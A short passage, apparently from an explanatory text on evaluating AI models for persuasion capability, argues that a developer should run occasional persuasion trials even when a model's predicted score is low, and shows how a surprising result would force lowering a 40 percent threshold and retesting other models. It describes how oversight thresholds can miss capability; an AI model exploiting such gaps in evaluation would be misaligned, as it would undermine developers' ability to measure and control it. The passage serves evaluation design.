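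A developer can reduce these risks by running an occasional trial even when the prediction score is low. If a model at 20 percent of the ceiling gave a persuader 5 extra points, the 40 percent mark would be too high, and the developer would have to lower it and retest its other models.
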